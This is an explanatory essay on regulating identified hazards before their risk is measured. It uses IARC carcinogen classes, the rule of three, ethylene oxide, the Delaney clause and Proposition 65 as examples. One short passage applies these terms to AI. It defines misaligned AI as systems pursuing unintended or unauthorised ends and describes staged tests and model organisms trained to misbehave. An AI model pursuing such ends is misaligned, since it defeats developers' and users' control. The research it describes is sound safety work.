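# Regulating on an identified hazard before the risk is measured

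## Hazard, risk and why the rate is usually known last

Regulators who oversee chemicals, medicines and workplaces often learn that something can cause harm well before they learn how often it does. A typical file at that stage contains a few animal experiments in which a substance produced tumours, laboratory work on how it might do so, and a handful of reports from doctors whose patients fell ill after exposure. It has no reliable count of the people harmed, and often no count of the people exposed. The regulator can wait for those counts, which may take decades, or act on the evidence in the file, as the United States did when it suspended the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977. Regulators now face a similar choice over artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers have demonstrated some kinds of misbehaviour in AI systems, but nobody has a good estimate of how often they occur in ordinary use.

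A hazard is something that can cause a given harm under some circumstances. A risk is the probability and severity of that harm at a given level of exposure. Asbestos is a hazard both when it is sealed inside a wall and when it is dust in the air of a mill, but the risk is much greater in the mill because people inhale the dust.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, bases its classification of carcinogens on this distinction. The preamble to its *Monographs* (IARC, 2019) defines a cancer hazard as an agent "capable of causing cancer" and a cancer risk as an estimate of the probability of cancer at some level of exposure. Its classes therefore grade the strength of the evidence that an agent can cause cancer, not how many cancers it causes. IARC identifies hazards even when the risk appears low, because many people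 may be exposed at low levels and exposure in many populations is undocumented. The two terms are easy to confuse. Until 2019, the title of IARC's own series included the phrase "evaluation of carcinogenic risks", although the programme's objective was to identify hazards.

### From hazard to risk in four steps

The usual account of how an agency gets from a hazard to a risk dates from 1983. A committee of the US National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences, set it out in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, often called the Red Book. The definitions come from its first chapter, *The Nature of Risk Assessment*.

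Hazard identification is the judgement that an agent can cause a harm, made before anyone estimates how often it does. In theory it answers a yes-or-no question, but the human data are definitive for few chemicals. Assessors therefore ask instead whether the agent causes cancer in test animals, and take a positive answer as evidence that it may endanger any exposed person.

Dose-response assessment relates the amount of the agent to the incidence of the harm. It usually requires extrapolating from high doses to low ones and from animals to humans.

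Exposure assessment estimates who is exposed to the agent, how much, how often and for how long. How a product is used can matter as much as the product itself. The same solvent gives a far larger dose in a small closed room than outdoors.

Risk characterisation combines the dose-response and exposure estimates into an expected amount of harm. If a dose adds a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 and two million people receive it, the expected harm is 20 extra cancers. The committee thought this step needed no new science, though it does need judgement about how to group together people of differing sensitivity.

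A rate of harm in the population comes only at the end of this sequence, and an agency can stop before then. The committee noted that an assessment might end at hazard identification, either because the assessors find no adverse effect or because the agency "elects to take regulatory action without further analysis", for reasons of policy or because a statute requires it. So the scheme allowed action on a hazard alone from the beginning. The committee separated the choice of what to do about a hazard from the assessment and called it risk management, because it depends on value judgments such as how much risk is acceptable and what cost of control is reasonable.

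According to the committee's figures, which date from the late 1970s, scientists had definitely linked fewer than 30 agents with cancer in humans, while about 1,500 substances had reportedly caused cancer in animals, a few of them in studies of doubtful quality. Scientists had tested only about 7,000 of the more than five million known substances for carcinogenicity. The list of proven human carcinogens has grown since, but human evidence was scarce enough then that the committee treated inference from animals as the normal case.

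### What each kind of evidence can show

Animal experiments are good at identifying hazards but poor at measuring the rate of harm, and both follow from their design. In the standard test of the Red Book's day, researchers gave one group of rats or mice the highest dose the animals could tolerate, another group half that dose, and a control group none. High doses make it more likely that an effect, if there is one, will show up in a modest number of animals. But these doses far exceed what people encounter, and critics object that a massive dose may overwhelm the body's normal means of detoxification and cause tumours that a small dose never would. Species also differ in how they break chemicals down.

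IARC has a partial answer to these objections. Most human carcinogens that have been adequately studied in animals cause tumours in at least one species, and for some agents the animal result came before the human one. IARC concedes that this does not prove that every animal carcinogen also causes cancer in humans, but it treats an animal carcinogen as a potential human hazard unless there is strong evidence to the contrary, such as evidence that the tumours arise through a mechanism that does not operate in humans.

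Mechanistic evidence concerns how an agent causes harm, such as by damaging DNA. Much of it comes from quick, cheap laboratory tests on cells. The 1983 committee observed that most chemical carcinogens cause mutations and that many chemicals that cause mutations are carcinogens, so a positive test raises suspicion. It thought such tests were rarely, if ever, sufficient to show that a chemical causes cancer without a positive animal study. IARC has given strong mechanistic evidence a growing role since 1991, partly because it helps scientists judge whether a tumour in a rat is relevant to people. But evidence that a chemical damages DNA does not establish how often it causes harm, which also depends on how many people absorb enough of it and how often their cells fail to repair the damage.

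A case report describes one or a few instances of harm, with no comparison group and usually no count of those exposed. It is weak evidence because people fall ill for many reasons, and some of them will have taken any given drug the week before. Yet IARC credits many of the early discoveries of occupational cancer hazards to workers and their doctors, who noticed too many cancers among people in one trade. IARC considers case reports inadequate by themselves except in rare circumstances, when the risk is high and the exposure unusual, as with aristolochic acid, a toxin in certain plants. In such cases, coincidence becomes a poor explanation because an uncommon disease keeps appearing in people who share an uncommon exposure.

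Epidemiology is the study of how often harm occurs in human populations, usually by comparing exposed with unexposed people. Of these sources, only epidemiology observes the rate in humans directly, and the 1983 committee called its positive findings the most convincing evidence about human risk. Its results can still be wrong. A small study may find a difference by chance. Bias can arise if the way investigators recruit or measure people depends on their exposure or illness. Confounding occurs when another factor, such as smoking, is associated with the exposure and causes the harm. Confounding is less likely to explain a large relative risk than a small one, so epidemiology works best on severe hazards and worst on those that raise the rate of a common disease by a few per cent.

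### Why counting takes so long

The obvious obstacle to measuring cancer risk is time. IARC notes that more than 20 years sometimes pass between first exposure and a diagnosed tumour, and concludes that studies with much less than about 30 years of follow-up cannot provide evidence that an agent does not cause cancer. For a chemical that entered wide use in 2010, no study could provide that evidence before about 2040. The 1983 committee wrote that nobody would want to release new substances "only to discover years later that they were powerful carcinogenic agents".

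Drug reactions often appear within days or weeks, but a regulator cannot calculate their rate from case reports alone. The reports give it a doubtful count of reactions and no count of the people who took the drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives reports from patients, doctors and manufacturers through its Adverse Event Monitoring System, which the FDA says replaced an older database in March 2026. Some reports are duplicates, and nobody has verified that the product caused the event. The FDA states that users cannot estimate rates of occurrence from these reports. openFDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview*, a guide to the older database, adds that many products appear often in the reports simply because many people take them.

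Most harm also never reaches the database. *Under-reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), a systematic review, gathered 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked intensively for reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not, and half of the studies fell between 82% and 98%. Even in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%. A regulator can't correct for this by multiplying the reports by a fixed factor, because the share of reactions reported varies. openFDA lists publicity and the time a drug has been on the market among the things that affect reporting, so a news story can increase the number of reports without any change in the harm. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care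 Professionals*, still describe under-reporting as a major limitation of voluntary systems. Their earlier review had linked it closely to what health professionals know and believe about reporting.

Rare outcomes are hard to count even with perfect reporting, and harder still when the harm is not distinctive. Suppose a chemical causes cancer in 1 of every 10,000 people exposed, and 1 person in 10 gets the same cancer anyway. By the standard formula for sample size, a study would need roughly 140 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No such study is possible, although the chemical would cause 100 cancers in every million people exposed.

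### The rule of three

When the harm is distinctive enough that any case would stand out, it is much simpler to calculate how high the rate could still be after a record with no cases. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained the calculation to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. If none of n patients suffered the event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n, a formula they credit to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

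The derivation takes a few lines. If each use causes harm with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n uses all pass without harm is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The approximation is good once n exceeds about 30.

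A surgeon with 300 clean operations can rule out, with 95% confidence, a complication rate above 1 in 100. Most people would infer more from a perfect record. A drug trial with 3,000 patients and no case of liver failure can rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, there would be about a 74% chance of no cases in the trial, and about 100 of the first million patients after approval would then have liver failure. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million observations without a case.

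Those observations count only if somebody would have noticed the harm. If only a fraction d of cases is noticed and reported, the limit becomes 3/(d × n). At the median under-reporting rate found in the 2006 review, d is 0.06, so the number of clean uses needed rises from three million to 50 million. The formula also assumes that the observed uses resemble the ones that matter, which no amount of data can guarantee.

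The limit is a ceiling and should not serve as a best guess, since a true rate of zero would also produce zero cases in 300 operations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that building a larger calculation from such ceilings compounds the pessimism, so the result is more cautious than the stated 95%.

### No estimate and a wide range

Regulators and their critics often call a rate "unknown", which can mean two things. It can mean that nobody has any basis for an estimate. Twelve case reports, for example, are compatible with almost any rate if nobody knows how many people took the drug or what share of cases doctors report. It can also mean that there is an estimate, but with very wide limits. Zero cases in 1,000 uses is compatible with any rate from zero to 0.3%, but it does rule out 5%.

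A little information is often enough to put a wide range on a rate that had no estimate. Suppose sales records show that between 100,000 and a million people took the drug behind those twelve reports, and suppose doctors report between 2% and 18% of cases, the range covering the middle half of the studies in the 2006 review. If the drug did cause all twelve, the true number of cases is between about 67 and 600, and the rate is between roughly 1 in 15,000 and 1 in 170. The top of that range is 90 times the bottom. A regulator may still be able to use it, because the entire range may lie above or below the rate at which a restriction would start to do more good than harm.

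Animal data also produce wide ranges of risk estimates. Regulators typically worry about risks between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, but the largest animal study on record in 1983, which used 24,000 animals, could measure only the dose that raises tumour incidence by 1%. To estimate risks below that level, assessors fit a curve to the data and extend it. The National Academies committee showed five such curves fitted to one experiment in which mice received benzopyrene, a chemical found in soot. All five fitted the observed doses about equally well but diverged widely at lower doses, where the threshold curve fell to zero risk. The committee doubted that any practicable experiment could identify the right curve by its fit, though most experts would have discarded the curve with the highest risks at low doses because it had no plausible biological mechanism.

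### The corresponding terms for AI

The AI systems at issue are mostly language models, which developers train on large amounts of text instead of writing them rule by rule. As a result, even the developers learn much of a model's behaviour by testing it. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend or authorise. Researchers look for misalignment with staged tests, in which they construct a situation to see whether a model misbehaves. They also build model organisms, which are AI models they deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. Like the high-dose animal test, these methods help show whether a harm can occur. The deployment rate is the share of real uses in which a model misbehaves in a specified way. Three million real uses without a recorded case would put this rate below one in a million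 only if somebody checking the records would have recognised a case.

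## How IARC turns mixed evidence into a cancer hazard class

IARC has sorted evidence of this mixed quality since 1971. Pasqual, Kunzmann and colleagues, some of whom work at IARC, report in *Establishing environmental causes of childhood cancer* (2026) that by October 2026 IARC had placed 135 agents in Group 1 (carcinogenic to humans), 98 in Group 2A (probably carcinogenic) and 329 in Group 2B (possibly carcinogenic). An agent can be a chemical, a virus, a form of radiation or an occupation such as painting. IARC reviews only agents that people may encounter and for which there is already some evidence to assess, so these counts do not show what share of all substances cause cancer.

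### Who does the grading

About every five years, an advisory group recommends agents for review after scientists, governments and the public submit nominations. For each volume, IARC recruits a working group of specialists, who meet in Lyon for about eight days. Subgroups on exposure, human cancer, animal cancer and mechanism revise drafts prepared before the meeting, and the whole group then decides the classification by consensus. If members disagree substantially about the science, the published volume may describe the competing interpretations and roughly how much support each had.

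Participants declare their financial interests, including paid work as expert witnesses, and IARC publishes a summary of these declarations about two months before the meeting. An expert who has essential knowledge but also a disqualifying conflict of interest can attend as an "invited specialist", who joins the discussion but does not draft text on the cancer data or take part in the evaluation. Observers from interested parties can watch but may not lobby anyone.

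Most members of a working group have published research on the agents under review or on exposure to them. This gives them a different kind of stake, since a researcher who has spent years on a suspected carcinogen may be reluctant to conclude that the evidence is weak. IARC replies that decades of experience have shown the value of specialised knowledge, and that the great majority of members care more about an objective evaluation than about promoting their own results. IARC is judging its own process here, so its view should carry limited weight, but a panel with no knowledge of the agent would also have problems.

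### How the group grades each stream

The human evidence is "sufficient" when the group concludes that exposure causes cancer, having ruled out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. It is "limited" when a causal explanation is credible but the group cannot rule out all three. It is "inadequate" when there are no studies, or when the studies are too poor, too few or too inconsistent to support a conclusion either way.

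Studies had linked petrol to acute lymphoblastic leukaemia in children, but many relied on parents' memories of exposure, and the parents of a sick child may search their memories harder than other parents do. Pasqual and colleagues report that in 2025 the working group could not rule out this recall bias, or chance, and graded the evidence as limited, the middle grade. The group grades the evidence for each cancer separately, and the strongest grade counts towards the class. Petrol still went into Group 1 because there was sufficient evidence that it causes bladder cancer and a different leukaemia in adults.

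The other decision concerned human cytomegalovirus, a common virus, and the same childhood leukaemia. Researchers had tested blood spots that hospitals had stored from newborns, so the results did not depend on anyone's memory. But few newborns carry the virus, which made the estimates imprecise, and the studies could not rule out unmeasured confounders. IARC again graded the evidence as limited and, with no stronger evidence to add, put the virus in Group 2B.

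Evidence from animals usually counts as sufficient when an agent caused more malignant tumours in two species, or in two independent studies of one species. One well-conducted study can be enough if both sexes of a species developed more malignant tumours, and in exceptional cases a single striking result in one sex is enough. A single experiment that falls short of this, or one that produced only benign tumours, normally counts as limited evidence.

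Mechanistic evidence is strong when results from several experimental systems agree and fit together. The word describes the evidence and has nothing to do with the potency of the agent. To organise this material, which is large and varied, working groups check each agent against ten key characteristics that Smith and colleagues drew up in 2016 from the properties of known human carcinogens. A carcinogen may do one or more of the following:

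1. react readily with DNA and proteins, or turn into something that does so inside the body (an "electrophile")
2. damage genetic material
3. impair DNA repair or make the genome unstable
4. change which genes are active without changing the DNA sequence
5. cause oxidative stress, a build-up of reactive oxygen compounds in cells
6. cause chronic inflammation
7. suppress the immune system
8. act through the receptors that hormones and other signals use
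9. allow cells to divide indefinitely
10. alter how cells multiply, die or obtain nutrients

The list gives working groups a common set of questions, which they had lacked. But Smith and colleagues began with agents already in Group 1, so it shows what carcinogens have in common but not how many harmless substances share those properties. IARC acknowledges this problem for oxidative stress, which non-carcinogens also cause, and advises caution when it appears without other characteristics.

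### How the grades combine

The table gives the general rules.

| Class | Evidence that leads to it | Agents, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1: carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence in humans; or sufficient evidence in animals plus strong mechanistic evidence in exposed humans | 135 |
| Group 2A: probably carcinogenic | Generally two of these three: limited evidence in humans; sufficient evidence in animals; strong evidence that the agent has key characteristics of carcinogens. At least one must involve exposed humans or human cells or tissues | 98 |
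| Group 2B: possibly carcinogenic | Generally one of the same three | 329 |
| Group 3: not classifiable | Any other combination | Not part of this count |

A working group can also place an agent in Group 2A if the agent's mechanism closely resembles that of one already in Group 1 or 2A. In exceptional cases, the working group may depart from the rules if it explains why.

Sufficient evidence of cancer in humans places an agent in Group 1 whatever the other evidence shows, while animal evidence alone takes it no higher than Group 2B. Between these cases, the classification depends heavily on where researchers observed the mechanism. If a chemical causes tumours in rats and mice, nobody has studied cancer in the people who handle it, and strong evidence that it damages DNA comes only from animals and other experimental systems, it belongs in Group 2B. The same finding in human cells moves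 it to Group 2A, and in the blood of exposed workers to Group 1, even though no study has measured cancer in those workers.

A working group places an agent in Group 3 when the only evidence that it causes cancer is animal tumours whose mechanism does not operate in humans. Group 3 often means that research has large gaps, and it is not a finding of safety. IARC has no class for harmless agents, so the most a working group can do is add a sentence describing the agent as well studied and without evidence of carcinogenic activity.

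### Ethylene oxide: from three cases to Group 1

Ethylene oxide is a gas that manufacturers use to make antifreeze, plastics and other products. It also sterilises about half of all medical devices in the United States, including many that heat or radiation would damage. IARC placed it in Group 1 without sufficient evidence from human cancer studies.

In 1979 Swedish physicians reported three cases of leukaemia among about 230 workers at a factory that sterilised hospital equipment with ethylene oxide gas. Ordinary rates would have produced about 0.2 cases. If cases arise independently, the chance of three or more when 0.2 are expected is roughly 1 in 900. Doctors later changed one of the three diagnoses, and the chance of two or more cases is about 1 in 57. Even the 1 in 900 figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the physicians did the calculation in response to noticing the cases.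 Among several hundred small factories, one or two might have such a cluster by chance. The sterilising mixture also contained methyl formate, and the reports could not separate its effects from those of ethylene oxide.

The cluster deserved attention mainly because laboratory work had already shown that ethylene oxide causes mutations. Researchers went on to carry out further studies of workers, and experiments showed that the gas causes tumours in rodents. In 1987 IARC placed it in Group 2A, based on limited evidence in humans and sufficient evidence in animals. The same two grades lead to Group 2A under today's rules.

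IARC moved ethylene oxide to Group 1 in 1994, although the working group still graded the human cancer studies as limited. The new evidence concerned how the gas acts in the human body. Researchers had found more chromosome damage in the white blood cells of exposed workers than in those of unexposed people. They had also measured how much of the gas had bound to the workers' haemoglobin, and the amount rose with exposure. These results showed that the gas entered the human body and reacted there, and that workers had the type of genetic damage expected of a carcinogen. Together with the tumours in rodents, this was enough for Group 1. IARC now cites ethylene oxide as an agent whose classification was based in large part on a single key characteristic, damage to genetic material.

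How convincing this is depends on how reliably chromosome damage in blood cells leads to cancer. Studies of thousands of workers could easily have missed a moderate increase in a rare cancer, though a sceptic can argue that they ought to have revealed a large one, and that cells repair much of their damage. But a chemical that causes tumours in two species, by a mechanism also seen in exposed humans, is unlikely to be harmless to people without some special reason. The 1994 decision seems sound as a judgement that ethylene oxide can cause cancer, but it did not include an estimate of how many cancers to expect near a sterilising plant.

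### Putting a number on it

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried to supply that figure. It first estimated the gas's potency in 1985, according to its proposal to relax the limits on sterilising plants, *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026). In 2006 it reviewed the emission limits it had set for these plants in 1994. Using a Californian estimate that built on the 1985 work, it concluded that the limits already protected the public with an ample margin of safety.

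Ten years later the EPA published a new assessment that drew on much longer follow-up of workers. The EPA found the gas about 60 times more carcinogenic than previously thought, as the Los Angeles Times' *Federal EPA moves to roll back recent limits on ethylene oxide* (2026) reports. The EPA first classified ethylene oxide as a human carcinogen in 2016, according to the AP's *EPA moves to weaken pollution limits on chemical used to sterilize medical equipment* (2026). IARC had done so 22 years earlier.

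The new assessment estimated the added lifetime risk of cancer at 0.003 for each microgram of the gas per cubic metre of air, or 0.005 when adjusted for children's greater sensitivity. At the adjusted figure, a person who breathes 0.02 micrograms per cubic metre throughout life has an added risk of 1 in 10,000.

No study could detect one extra cancer among 10,000 people, so the estimate has to come from people with far heavier exposure. The National Academies' *Review of Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's Ethylene Oxide Development Support Document* (2025) describes the two groups of workers that most of the argument is about. The first is 1,896 men who made chemicals at Union Carbide, with an average cumulative exposure of 67 ppm-years (one ppm-year is a year's work in air containing one part per million). The second is 18,235 men and women who worked in sterilising plants and were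 followed by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. Their mean cumulative exposure was 27 ppm-years and their median was 5.6.

Outdoor air in the United States generally contains less than one part per billion of the gas. Someone who breathed one part per billion for 70 years would accumulate 0.07 ppm-years, an eightieth of the median for workers in the sterilising plants. The true gap is somewhat smaller because neighbours breathe the air day and night, not just during work shifts, but assessors must still extend the risk curve well below the exposures that provide most of the data.

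In 2019, EPA staff examined how much the choice of curve affected the estimated potency. Several models had fitted the data well, and another reasonable choice could have lowered the estimate by a factor of up to two. Using the central statistical estimate instead of the cautious upper limit could have lowered it by a factor of up to three, and both changes together by up to five. A fivefold reduction would lower the expected harm in the neighbourhood above from one extra cancer to 0.2. The reduced potency estimate would still be about 12 times the one the EPA used before 2016.

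### The dispute over the worker studies

The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which issues the state's air permits, published its own assessment of ethylene oxide in 2020 and estimated a far lower potency. Texas plants account for nearly half of all U.S. emissions of the chemical, so the state has a large economic interest in the result. But Texas asked the National Academies to review its work.

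One major disagreement is whether to count breast cancer. Texas left it out after comparing the number of cases among workers with the number in the general population. Such comparisons can hide harm because employers tend to hire healthy people, who would have had less disease than average without the exposure. Epidemiologists call this the healthy worker effect, and they usually avoid it by comparing heavily exposed workers with lightly exposed ones in the same workforce. Texas argued that the effect did not apply to breast cancer. The National Academies committee disagreed, pointing out that breast cancer became more common as exposure rose within the sterilising workforce, and that the data on deaths supported this.

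The committee also objected that Texas had tested its model of lymphoid cancer against 25 deaths that no peer-reviewed paper had reported. It agreed with Texas on some points, including that the body's own production of ethylene oxide might not help in setting the curve for outdoor air. The body makes a little of the gas, partly because gut bacteria produce a related one, and some argue that tiny additional amounts from outside therefore matter little. The committee was not asked to review the EPA's assessment, so its criticisms of Texas do not by themselves show that the EPA's figure is right.

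Two later decisions favour the EPA's figure, though neither tests it directly. In *Huntsman Petrochemical v. EPA* (2024), a federal appeals court rejected chemical companies' challenge to the EPA's use of the 2016 assessment, but it decided only that the companies had failed to show that the agency acted arbitrarily. In May 2026 California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) published its own draft estimate, *EtO Cancer Inhalation Unit Risk* (2026), which compares the EPA's methods with those of Texas. *Calif. steps up chemical reviews amid EPA program demise* (Borst, 2026) reports that OEHHA's director called the result "very similar" to the EPA's. OEHHA and the EPA drew on much of the same evidence, so their agreement supports the figure less than data from a second set of workers would.

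### The US rules in 2026

The EPA used its 2016 estimate to tighten the limits on about 90 commercial sterilising plants in April 2024. It expected the rule to cut their emissions by about 90%, and it required all but the smallest users to monitor emissions continuously. The EPA reports that the sterilising industry's association and several environmental and community groups brought separate court challenges to the rule in June 2024. In July 2025 President Trump exempted certain plants for two years beyond the rule's deadlines, though they must still meet the older standards. Truthdig's *Trump EPA Moves to Repeal Regulation of Cancer-Linked Chemical Ethylene Oxide* puts the number of exempted plants at about 40.

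In March 2026 the EPA proposed to withdraw the limits based on its risk estimate and to make continuous monitoring optional. Limits based on available technology would mostly remain. The EPA page *Proposed Reconsideration for 2024 Commercial Sterilizer Rule* still described the change as a proposal on 25 March, and both sides were filing comments in May. Unless the EPA adopts the proposal, the 2024 rule continues to apply to plants without an exemption.

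The first of the EPA's two main reasons for withdrawing the risk-based limits is legal. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to set limits based on the best available controls and then, within eight years, to check whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The EPA now reads this as allowing only one check, which it made in 2006. It assured commenters then that it could revisit any rule if sufficient evidence appeared, but it now says the remark referred to its periodic reviews of technology. If the EPA's reading of the Act prevails, it could not set new risk-based limits for these plants when a potency estimate rises after the eight years, as ethylene oxide's did. An agency that acts on early evidence depends heavily on being able to correct itself later, and the proposed reading would remove one way to do so.

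The other reason is uncertainty about potency at low concentrations. The EPA repeats the factors of two, three and five that its staff calculated in 2019 and notes that new studies have appeared since, including a follow-up of sterilisation workers that now covers 62 years. It says only that it is "plausible" that new information could change the estimate. It does not argue in the proposal that the studies point towards a lower risk, and it asks the public for evidence on the question.

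Most of the organisations arguing over the proposal have an interest in the result. The Ethylene Oxide Sterilization Association, whose members would pay for the controls, told the agency that the 2016 estimate is flawed (EOSA, 2026). Environmental and health groups that campaign for tighter limits argue that repeal would be unlawful (Earthjustice, *Comments of Public Health and Environmental Organizations*, 2026).

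The EPA expects repeal to save companies about $630 million over 20 years, or roughly $350,000 per plant per year if spread evenly. It also warns that the 2024 limits could interrupt the supply of sterile equipment, and a shortage of catheters or pacemakers would harm patients. Supporters of the rule reply that plants can comply with existing technology. According to EPA data, half of the facilities already remove 99.9% of the gas from one major source, the rooms where sterilised products air out. But only seven of 88 plants met all the standards when the agency adopted them, according to Truthdig.

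### What a class leaves out

This argument is almost entirely about ethylene oxide's potency, exposure to it and the cost of controlling it, rather than whether it can cause cancer. An IARC class contains no information about potency, exposure or cost. Working groups do describe who encounters an agent and at what levels, and they may report how risk rises with exposure within the range studied. But they do not extrapolate to lower exposures, and neither kind of information affects the class.

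Critics, many of them toxicologists or industry representatives, object that the classes therefore group together agents of very different danger. Group 1 includes processed meat, tobacco smoke and sulfur mustard, a chemical weapon. When IARC classified processed meat in 2015, it quoted estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide from diets high in processed meat and about a million from tobacco, roughly 30 times as many.

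The critics also say that people misread the classes as levels of risk. Newspapers reported that bacon was as bad as cigarettes, and the dispute over glyphosate, a weedkiller that IARC put in Group 2A the same year, was partly about what "probably carcinogenic" means. They argue that hazard classes cause needless alarm and push companies towards substitutes that may be worse, so agencies should publish a judgement only when they can say something about dose.

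The American Chemistry Council, which represents US chemical manufacturers, has campaigned for changes to the IARC programme, and its members lose sales when IARC lists their products. Many of the scientists who have publicly defended the programme have served on its working groups, so they are defending their own work. Neither interest shows that an argument is wrong. The difference between processed meat and tobacco, for example, is real regardless of who raises it.

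IARC replies that its classes grade only the evidence, and that "probably" and "possibly" have no numerical meaning. Logically, this answers the first objection, because a list of agents that can cause cancer can be sound even if some cause more of it than others. It is a much weaker answer to the second, because "probably carcinogenic" sounds like a statement of probability in ordinary English, and few people who see the phrase in a headline will look up the definition. IARC could reduce the confusion by printing an estimated number of cancers beside the class wherever a credible estimate exists, as it did informally for processed meat.

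Requiring such an estimate before IARC assigns a class would be a larger change, and the history of ethylene oxide counts against it. The 1994 hazard finding has not needed revision, but the potency figure available that year was about 60 times too low, according to the EPA's later estimate. If IARC had needed a number first, it would have relied on that figure or waited another 22 years for one that is still disputed.

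IARC holds that identifying a cancer hazard "should trigger some action to protect public health". It recommends no particular action and leaves the choice to governments, because the options depend on local exposure and national priorities. It also accepts that the action may be indirect, with a risk assessment first. A government can therefore do what IARC asks by responding to a Group 1 listing with either a study of exposure or an outright ban on the agent.

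## When the law lets a hazard finding trigger action

Some legislatures have decided in advance whether a hazard finding is enough to justify action. Under a few statutes, the finding automatically triggers a ban or a compulsory warning, while others require the agency to show that the risk is large enough to matter. European law and world trade law let an agency act on incomplete evidence as long as it keeps gathering more.

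### The Delaney Clause and Red No. 3

The best-known automatic rule is the Delaney clause, named after the New York congressman James Delaney. Congress added it to US food law in 1958, and it bars the FDA from finding a food additive safe if the additive causes cancer "when ingested by man or animal". Congress passed a matching clause for colour additives in 1960. One sound animal experiment is enough evidence, and the agency must then refuse or withdraw approval, however small the dose or useful the additive.

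In 1958 scientists knew of few carcinogens, nobody could say what dose of one was safe, and chemists could not detect the traces they measure today. As testing improved, the FDA tried to make an exception for trivial risks. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) it defended a cosmetic dye, Orange No. 17, whose lifetime cancer risk it estimated at no more than 1 in 19 billion. At that rate, exposing everyone on Earth would be expected to cause less than one cancer. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Congress had meant the Delaney Clause to be "extraordinarily rigid", as the FDA recounts in the Federal Register (2025), and that it allowed no such exception.

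That precedent left the FDA little choice over Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye used in sweets, cakes and some medicines. In two experiments published in 1987, male rats fed a diet containing up to 4% dye developed thyroid tumours. Female rats, mice, gerbils and dogs did not develop cancer. The dye seems to act by raising a hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and rodents are far more sensitive to such changes than people. The FDA estimated that the heaviest consumers took in 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Male rats showed no thyroid effect at 35.8 milligrams, about 143 times as much (the FDA gives the margin as 210-fold, which does not match its own figures). The agency concluded that the dye met its ordinary safety standard, a reasonable certainty of no harm, but in January 2025 it revoked the approval "as a matter of law".

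If the FDA has read the evidence correctly, its action against the dye was a false positive, because the dye is harmless. IARC's rules might have prevented this, since they discount animal tumours caused by a mechanism that does not operate in humans. The FDA could not discount them. It also declined to consult an advisory committee because, it said, the finding in rats required no scientific judgement. The case for harmlessness is open to some doubt. The FDA (2025) told the public that the way the dye causes cancer in male rats does not occur in humans, but conceded in the formal order that nobody has determined the exact mechanism.

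The clause also worked slowly for an automatic rule. The FDA had concluded by 1990 that the dye caused cancer in rats, and it ended the dye's use in cosmetics that year. It left the approval for food in place for another 35 years and repealed it only after the Center for Science in the Public Interest and other groups petitioned. A company that uses the dye to check whether medicated animal feed is evenly mixed then filed an objection, which suspended the repeal. *FDA Denies Request for Public Hearing on Repeal of Authorizations*, a post on the law firm blog The Daily Intake, reports that the FDA has since rejected the objection. Manufacturers have until 15 January 2027 to remove the dye from food and until 18 January 2028 to remove it from medicines.

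Mistakenly banning Red No. 3 would do fairly little harm, since confectioners can use other dyes. Congress has been less willing to accept the clause where its effects would be more disruptive. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the US market, because it caused bladder tumours in rats. Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead. Scientists later attributed the tumours to a mechanism peculiar to rats, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. Congress also exempted pesticide residues from the clause in 1996, four years after a federal court held in *Les v. Reilly* that the EPA could not allow even trivial cancer risks from them.

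When companies can't argue about dose after a hazard finding, they have a strong reason to attack the experiment itself. Thomas (2026) describes one such fight in *'In the absence of adequate data on humans'*, a history drawn from IARC's archives. In 1982 the US National Toxicology Program, which tests chemicals on animals for the government, found more pancreatic cancer in animals dosed with methylene chloride, a solvent used to decaffeinate coffee. The finding could have led the FDA to ban the solvent. A food industry association objected that the corn oil in which researchers had given the solvent could have biased the result, and it helped to prevent publication. The objection may have been sound, but the association had far more reason to press it than if the finding had led only to a risk assessment.

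### Proposition 65 and the burden of proof

California voters adopted a milder automatic rule in 1986. Proposition 65 requires the state to keep a list of chemicals known to cause cancer or reproductive harm, and requires businesses with ten or more employees to warn people before exposing them to anything on it. A committee of state experts can add a chemical if valid testing has clearly shown that it causes cancer. The state can also add chemicals based on the findings of certain outside bodies, including the EPA and IARC. Officials have almost no discretion to refuse to list most agents that IARC puts in Group 1 or 2A, or those in Group 2B with sufficient animal evidence.

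A law that uses IARC's classes is also affected when IARC changes a classification. Thomas gives the example of DEHP, a chemical that makes plastics flexible. IARC classified it as possibly carcinogenic in 1987, based on rodent studies, and the EPA followed with a similar classification and limits on DEHP in drinking water. Around 2000, an IARC working group moved DEHP to Group 3 because it believed that the rodent mechanism did not apply to people. In 2011, another working group set that reasoning aside and moved it back.

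An IARC classification can trigger a warning requirement under California's Proposition 65, but a business need not warn if it can show that lifetime exposure at the level in question poses no significant risk. For carcinogens, the state defines this as no more than one extra cancer in 100,000 people. *IARC's Precautionary Science*, Schachtman's critique for the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, therefore overstates the law when it claims that IARC's classes trigger warnings "regardless of actual exposure risk". Still, the business has to prove that the risk is low enough, and private citizens can sue over a missing warning and collect a quarter of any penalty, plus legal fees. Many firms therefore find it cheaper to print a warning than to pay for an exposure study.

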